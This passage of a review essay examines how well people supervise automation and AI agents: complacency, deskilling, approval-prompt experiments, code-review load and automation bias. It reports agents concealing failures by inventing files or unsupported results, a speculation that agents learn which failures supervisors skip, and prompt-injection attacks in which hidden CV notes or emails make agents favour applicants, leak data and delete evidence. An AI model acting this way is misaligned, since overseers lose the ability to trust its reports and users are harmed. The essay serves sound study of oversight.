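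That caution seems right. If mind wandering explained everything, measured sensitivity should fall too, as it did for the supervisor in the earlier table who was not paying attention for a quarter of the time. Caruso and colleagues found no such fall. In the new data, rarity was clearly associated with more mind wandering only on displays that contained a target, yet participants could not know in advance which displays those were, so boredom should have affected both kinds. Finding a target may have led people to say they had been concentrating, in which case misses would produce reports of mind wandering instead of the reverse.

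### Checking less often

Participants in a search experiment are shown every display, but a supervisor with other work to do also has to decide when to look.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues studied that decision in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), with 24 adults and a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks to hold it at the right level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned sixteen times every ten minutes. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

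For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

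The participants with alternating software soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that it missed. Those with constant software caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the two hours. When the researchers switched off the software's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not match the alternating group.

Within the constant group, whether the software missed 2 malfunctions in ten minutes or 7 made no significant difference. The software's consistency seems to have mattered more than its accuracy. The subgroups were tiny, probably six people each, so a moderate difference might not have shown up. Still, people monitored the software poorly even when it missed almost half of the faults, as long as it missed the same number each time.

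*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) appears to report this experiment again, along with a second one in which participants only had to watch the gauges. In the second experiment, they caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. The complacency in the first experiment therefore depended on having other work to do, as a developer does when writing code while an agent runs. A safety driver is supposed to do nothing but supervise, but may look at a phone, as the driver did before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

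Few organisations would use software that missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) used a more realistic test, in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Among participants who had all three tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Those who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late. Reduced checking and the decline in vigilance over a watch can evidently occur together.

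Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not remove it. They see attention as the link between complacency and automation bias.

### Is it a mistake to check less?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray thought researchers had been unfair to the people they studied. In a 2000 paper quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, and should look least often at those that seldom need attention. Even someone who divided their attention perfectly would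 therefore miss an occasional failure of a reliable machine. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher would have to show that they checked less often than they should have.

Suppose, for example, that reading an approval prompt properly takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of dangerous actions, and that a dangerous action takes the developer ten hours to repair. If 1% of actions are dangerous, reading a prompt saves an average of 288 seconds of repair time (0.01 × 0.8 × 36,000), far more than the 20 seconds it takes. If 0.01% are dangerous, it saves only about 3 seconds, so a developer who skims prompts is making sensible use of the time.

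The 1992 participants do not fit this description very well. Those whose software missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes had much more to gain from checking than those whose software missed two, but they did not detect a significantly larger share. The constant group also got no visible benefit from neglecting the gauges, because both groups did about equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks.

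*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the comparison that Moray asked for. The model calculates the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation of this kind and penalizes departures from it. When applied to earlier data, it gives higher penalties to people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. But the best pattern in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas for the developer above it changes with reliability. The result therefore depends heavily on how the model sets penalties, and it is at best suggestive evidence that the participants monitored poorly.

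Moray was right that a missed failure does not prove complacency, but that does not settle whether the organisation should be content. The best amount of checking depends on whose losses are counted, so skimming could be reasonable for the developer and still leave everyone else worse off. If a dangerous action exposes customers' data, for example, the total harm could be 100 times the developer's ten hours. At a failure rate of 0.01%, reading a prompt would then again save the equivalent of 288 seconds, nearly all of it for the benefit of other people.

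To check sensibly, supervisors also need a good estimate of how often the system fails. Those who check rarely will notice few failures and may then check even less, much as in Gawron's vicious circle.

### Losing track of the system

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Conditions are then likely to be abnormal and to demand more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than before automation and has not followed the process closely enough to know its present state.

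Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators so rarely practise, even though automation is usually expected to save money on staff. She also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant bring skills from years of manual work that their successors will have had no chance to acquire. The same could happen in software. Many people who now review agents' code learned to judge it by writing their own, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an AI system's help may never develop the foundations they would need to supervise the system.

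Her point about knowing the present state of the process concerns what researchers now call *situation awareness*, perceiving the relevant facts of a situation and understanding what they mean. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make a choice. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves than people who had worked without it.

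These participants perceived the basic facts about as well as the others did, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because the participants had been taking in information passively instead of working with it. Complacency alone would not explain this result. Similarly, a developer could read every line an agent displays and still be slow to understand what is going wrong.

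*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also lowered people's situation awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. An AI agent that plans and carries out a task is well past that point. The experiments used older kinds of automation, and the analysis is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

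### Losing the skill itself

The best-known recent evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of use, comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the video while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, so the researchers could see how well they did without it.

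In the three months before the AI system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This result is worrying for supervision because a doctor needs the same ability to find an adenoma unaided as to notice one that the AI system has missed. But the study was observational and compared two periods without a control group of doctors who never used the system, so a change in patients, workload or staffing could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but others may have affected the result.

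The study's later patients may also have had fewer adenomas than the earlier ones. Even with the AI system's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients during the second period, a smaller share than they had found without help in the first. The system could explain this drop only if it made doctors worse even while they were using it.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system's marker, a habit they could drop faster than they could regain a lost skill. The study does not show whether their detection recovered after a longer period without AI, so we can't tell whether they lost skill or formed a habit. The result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it is not enough evidence to conclude that AI assistance generally makes experts less able.

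### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer" in a self-reinforcing process. People who delegate work to an agent spend less time looking for evidence, considering alternatives and building knowledge. They then judge the agent's actions less well and rely on shortcuts. If developers treat the resulting approvals as a sign of success and train on them, later agents will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

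Direct evidence shows that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The same research describes developers as mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems harder to find. These observations show how people supervise agents now, but not that the same people would have supervised better before they started using agents, or that their judgement gets worse with each month of use.

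The evidence that supervisors lose ability is mostly indirect. It comes from older automation, other professions and people who use AI systems to produce work instead of supervising agents. One study recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model, but that may only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely on users' reports that supervision has become dull and that they struggle to pay attention. These reports are useful warnings, but they do not measure ability.

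The training loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential failure. There is evidence for some of its steps. People prefer and trust models that flatter them over models that flatter them less, and agents in tests have concealed failures by inventing files or reporting unsupported results. No study they cite follows the whole sequence, in which a supervisor's judgement worsens and their approvals then make an agent harder to supervise. They also suggest that agents could learn which failures a supervisor is unlikely to inspect, a possibility they infer from behaviour like the concealment in tests.

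A critic could argue that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is unfolding. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The comparison is weak, but this shows only that adapting to agents would be harder, not that people will fail to adapt.

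Greater reliability could also reduce the number of missed failures even if the supervisor lost some skill. In the earlier calculation, a supervisor with a d′ of 2.5 missed 10.5 failures in 10,000 actions when 1% of actions failed. If failures became ten times rarer and the supervisor's d′ fell to 1.5, the supervisor would miss about 7.8 on average, compared with 3.7 if d′ had stayed at 2.5.

Researchers could measure whether supervising agents causes such a loss. They could plant tests in developers' work before and after several months of supervising agents, then compare the change in d′ with that of similar developers who worked without agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for empirical research on how these abilities decline in practice.

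## How often do people catch dangerous actions by AI agents?

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code on most of its plans. New sessions would use a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, to check actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. To support the change, the company published what seems to be the largest test so far of whether people notice when they are asked to approve a dangerous action.

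### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. The testers answered Claude Code's approval prompts while working in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

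People blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to calculate how many commands both blocked and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
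| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. But a person who reviewed only the actions that a classifier flagged as doubtful would face far fewer prompts, and might do better than these testers.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a much steeper fall than on Mackworth's clock. Approval fatigue is a plausible cause, and so is the low-prevalence effect, since people who see fifty harmless prompts in a row learn that danger is rare.

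But even if every tester had done as well as the early group, about 83% would still have approved the command, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them effective supervisors.

### Doubts about the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change that lets its agents work longer without interruption. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security that year, nevertheless found the main conclusion believable. He pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about resistance to prompt injection.

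The rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and little reason to read a prompt, and they may have assumed that the study's organizers had made the environment safe. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know someone is assessing them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a dangerous command look routine.

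It is also unclear how well the testers understood shell commands. Anthropic's text refers to them as professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison quotes refers to them as developers. Someone who does not understand shell commands could study the prompt for a minute and still approve a dangerous one.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, which is a more serious gap because their sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated without it. The table shows the sensitivity that the same hit rate would imply under three assumed false-alarm rates.

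| Assumed share of safe prompts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.48 | 1.84 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 13.6% | 0.00 | 1.10 |

In the first row, the testers can tell dangerous commands from safe ones moderately well but hardly ever object. In the last row, they reject prompts at random. It is also possible that only about one tester in seven read the command when it appeared, and nearly all of those testers blocked it. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

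The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people early and late, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts quickly and are more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the late group may include more of them. Placing the dangerous command at random would reduce this problem if slow testers also got that far, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show it. It also doesn't give the number of testers in the late group. If there were 100, a rate of 5% would have a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. The late group would still look worse than the early one, but the size of the gap would be uncertain.

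The experiment measured how people typically perform, and a careful reviewer may do far better. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. That advice is consistent with the study only if those users read prompts much more carefully than the testers did.

### Approvals in everyday use

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because most of the prompts were probably safe. The increase is also weak evidence that users became less careful, since Anthropic may have counted differently the second time and newer models may propose fewer objectionable actions.

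The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they do not approve everything out of habit. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language and concern what the user wants. Many rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than concern about danger, but presentation probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that products use their most informative displays for plans and file edits, while the far more common prompts for single commands usually contain one line of raw text.

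Developers also seem to prefer being asked less often. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for adjusting how much an agent may do alone, surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

Many people no longer see prompts at all. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the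 agent can write and run a script. If these percentages all refer to active users, as they seem to, almost everyone who wrote such a rule gave up most of the protection that prompts offer.

The 97% therefore covers only the remaining prompts. One would expect people to reject a larger share of these, since the least patient users have turned prompts off and rules have removed the prompts for many routine commands.

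*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports involved both problems. These figures can't show how often people catch harmful actions, because a user who stops one usually has nothing to report.

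Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

This result points in the same direction as the experiment, but it is weaker evidence. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Looking only at flagged sessions can also be misleading, because if the pipeline flagged harmless sessions more readily when the classifier was on, serious cases would make up a smaller share of flagged sessions regardless of the true risk.

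### When failures are common

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of ordinary tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded the user's request, for example by spending money, deleting something or reading private information.

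One group approved or rejected every action. A second relied on a model to review them. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Yan's counts imply that the third group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. The group that approved actions one by one blocked about 60%, and the model's reviews blocked about 54%. Most of the required actions still went ahead in all three groups, so participants were not refusing everything.

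Participants in Yan's experiment missed two in five failures, but their 60% catch rate was still more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. How common failures were could explain much of the difference, because they made up 39% of the actions in Yan's experiment and participants had good reason to expect another. But participants also answered no more than 18 prompts, had no code to write and judged familiar matters such as payments and emails. To measure how much the failure rate contributed, an experiment would have to vary it alone. Until someone does that with agents, the 60% is best read as what people can manage under favourable conditions.

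The group with rules did worse mainly because its members approved excessive actions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. That explains why the rules settled so few decisions, but not why these participants then approved more than people who had set no rules. Perhaps having a policy made them feel that someone had already checked the action.

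### When the agent works for an attacker

In both of those experiments, a prompt told people they had a decision to make. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an attack while they are simply using an agent. The 303 participants worked through realistic tasks in nine scenarios, such as choosing the best job candidate with the help of an agent that screened applications. The researchers had compromised the agents. In one example, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that applicant. In another, a malicious email led the agent to send out private data and then delete the evidence.

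Only 8.6% of participants, about 26 people, perceived an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt able to perceive risks from AI. Participants had a job to finish, and the instructions deliberately omitted any mention of security. The study is therefore a poor guide to how a trained supervisor on duty would perform, though it closely matches the situation of an agent's ordinary user.

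Li and colleagues also report that technical experts were often more susceptible than others, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. But there were only about 26 detections across nine scenarios, so comparisons between groups within a scenario must rely on very few people. The researchers classed some participants as having a security mindset, meaning healthy scepticism and a habit of judging for themselves. These participants perceived attacks at a rate 39.5% higher than the rest, though most of them must still have missed the attack.

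### Watching an agent use the web

Web pages can also mislead an agent without planted instructions. *Dark patterns* are design tricks, such as pre-ticked boxes and confusing questions, that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one such trick. Each of their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. Participants could pause the recordings, and they skipped a task to reject what the agent was doing.

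In Tang and colleagues' results, supervised tasks went better than unaided ones for 10 of the 16 tricks, equally well for 4 and worse for 2, although they write that supervised tasks went better for 14.

Even the improvements do not all reflect good supervision. When Operator worked alone in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the tricks, so a supervisor who did nothing would have succeeded in those tasks. In the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user, so those tasks better show what the human contributed.

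| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised as unimportant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only appears to be required | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors avoided these five about 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Each figure in the table comes from about 10 to 12 people, so one person's choice changes it by 8 to 10 percentage points.

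Successful participants often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, without recognising the trick. This worked in a study where skipping a task carried no penalty, but a person who needed the purchase or booking might let the agent continue.

People supervising the agent also paid attention mostly to its behaviour, which left them less able to judge the page it was acting on. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and the web page, often missing actions as they did so.

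### Developers at work

In experiments, supervisors have about an hour to find one or a few failures. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to learn what they do in their normal jobs (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Mitchell and colleagues drew on these interviews for their account of developers' shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan.

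The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Those who did usually skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Even then, correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

They did much of their supervision before or after the run. Before it started, they restricted what the agent could do, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small tasks made constant watching less necessary, which is a fair defence of the practice as long as mistakes can be undone.

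Developers reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many skimmed file lists, summaries or function names. Asking the agent for a correction could create more work than it saved, because the agent might change other parts of the code and the developer then had to review everything again.

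Dhanorkar and colleagues did not observe this work directly, so they do not know how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 had experience with agents, and less experienced users may well supervise less thoroughly. Agents have also improved since the interviews, and developers who now give them longer tasks would have more to watch.

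The volume of code creates a further difficulty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured it at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a program, that each engineer completed. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of new ones as written by AI.

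The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

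The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more without comment. Reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have read everything as closely as before, although a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

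*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review at all, so reviewers may be spending more effort on some changes and none on others.

Reduced human review at He and colleagues' company did not obviously lower quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the automated reviews made up for the missing human ones, or the human reviews had never caught many serious faults. But developers reverse a change only after someone finds something wrong with it. The researchers also had no data on security incidents, so a change with an undiscovered weakness would have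 counted as a success.

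## What happens when people accept AI output they do not understand?

Someone who reads an AI's answer carefully but lacks the knowledge to judge it may believe they have checked it, whereas a developer who clicks "approve" without reading knows they have not. Often the careful reader has judged something else, such as how well the answer is written or whether it cites a source.

### Signs that stand in for understanding

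Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Developers do much the same when they trust an agent's plan or a passing test.

Clear writing is a fairly good sign that a person knows the subject. A colleague who writes clearly about a drug interaction, for example, has probably studied it. A language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong, so fluency is a much weaker sign that its output is correct. Fluent wording seems likely to make automation bias worse, although none of the studies covered by the review *Augmentation or erosion?* tested this directly.

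Tests and summaries have limits of their own. A test covers only what its author thought to check, and an agent's summary comes from the same system whose work is in question. When planted text has misled an agent, its final report may still describe the task as done as asked, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

Citations should be better evidence, because a reader can open the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 dermatology physicians used citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers with sources from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

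Three physicians rated the sources for 192 of the questions. The published percentages imply that a majority saw support for 143 of CORA's 168 correct answers, but also for 11 of its 24 wrong ones. Apparent support therefore raises the odds that an answer is right from 7:1 to 13:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. This is useful, but nearly half of the wrong answers passed the check.

The physicians seem to have relied heavily on whether a source appeared to support CORA's answer. When their own first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomize the sources, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

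It was still sensible, on average, for the physicians to change their minds. When a source seemed to support CORA and only one of CORA and the physician was right, CORA was right 121 times out of 144. Always deferring to CORA in those cases would have corrected far more errors than it introduced. But this assumes that CORA's errors are accidental, and past accuracy is a poor guide once someone can influence which answers are wrong.

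### Experts who receive wrong advice

The mammography experiment that the EDPS cites has become a standard reference on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked the 27 radiologists to grade each mammogram on the usual scale, BI-RADS. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

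*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023) reports that inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, though there were only five of them. No baseline is reported for unaided reading. Some of the gap must come from right suggestions improving readers' accuracy, so the harm wrong ones did to inexperienced readers' accuracy was probably smaller than 60 percentage points.

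A later experiment recorded where readers looked on mammograms. They found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI system had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In those cases they also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Part of the failure therefore seems to happen before readers make any judgement, which makes automation bias harder to separate from complacency than the definitions suggest.

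Experience helps people resist AI errors, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system. On scans where the system marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the system, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Each set of 30 readings probably came from three people, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the five experts in the mammography experiment were not immune.

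Similar trials now use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

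Physicians who received erroneous ChatGPT advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three with sound advice were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss would be larger still among those who read the advice.

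The trial shows that the training did not make physicians immune, but there was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the result does not show that physicians would have been better off without it.

A later trial suggests that people judge AI output by poor signs partly because they have no better ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some saw only its recommendations. Others were also told ChatGPT's general accuracy and shown an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three other language models. Those given the extra information scored 7.6 points higher.

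### Cognitive surrender

Doctors can check an AI's answer against their medical knowledge. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles that required some thought but no special knowledge. Each had an obvious answer that was wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

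In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could ask ChatGPT. Following hidden instructions, ChatGPT gave either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short justification. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's study, participants asked an AI assistant about roughly half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI system's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own thinking.

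"Surrender" may be too strong a word for what Shaw and Nave measured. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, so some participants who "followed" the assistant would have made the same mistake without it. The experiments did not record participants' reasoning, so they cannot distinguish someone who never considered the puzzle from someone who considered it, felt unsure and trusted a usually reliable tool. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational.

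In one further experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but not noticeably more likely to follow a wrong answer. In another, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected more than twice as many of the wrong answers as participants who got no rewards or feedback.

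We can treat rejecting the assistant's answer as an alarm and calculate signal detection measures. The table covers only puzzles on which participants asked the assistant.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

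Monetary rewards and feedback mainly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If they had only made people more suspicious, people would also have rejected more correct answers. Participants could evidently check answers better than they had been, which is encouraging for supervisors who understand their subject. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, and supervisors of AI agents seldom learn right away that they have approved a mistake.

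Even with rewards and feedback, participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles for which the assistant had a wrong answer. People given the same rewards and feedback solved 64.2% without access to the assistant.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third, participants were about as confident on puzzles where the assistant was wrong as on those where it was right. People were still more often right when they felt surer, but an organisation that asks for a second opinion only when a supervisor feels unsure would miss many of the errors the AI system introduced.

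### When explanations help

An explanation can give a supervisor reasons to check, but whether it helps depends on how much work the checking takes. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have an incentive to scrutinise the output. A worked calculation meets the first condition, since a reader can check each line faster than they could find the method. A coloured patch on a scan shows where a system found something suspicious, but the reader still has to decide whether it is a tumour.

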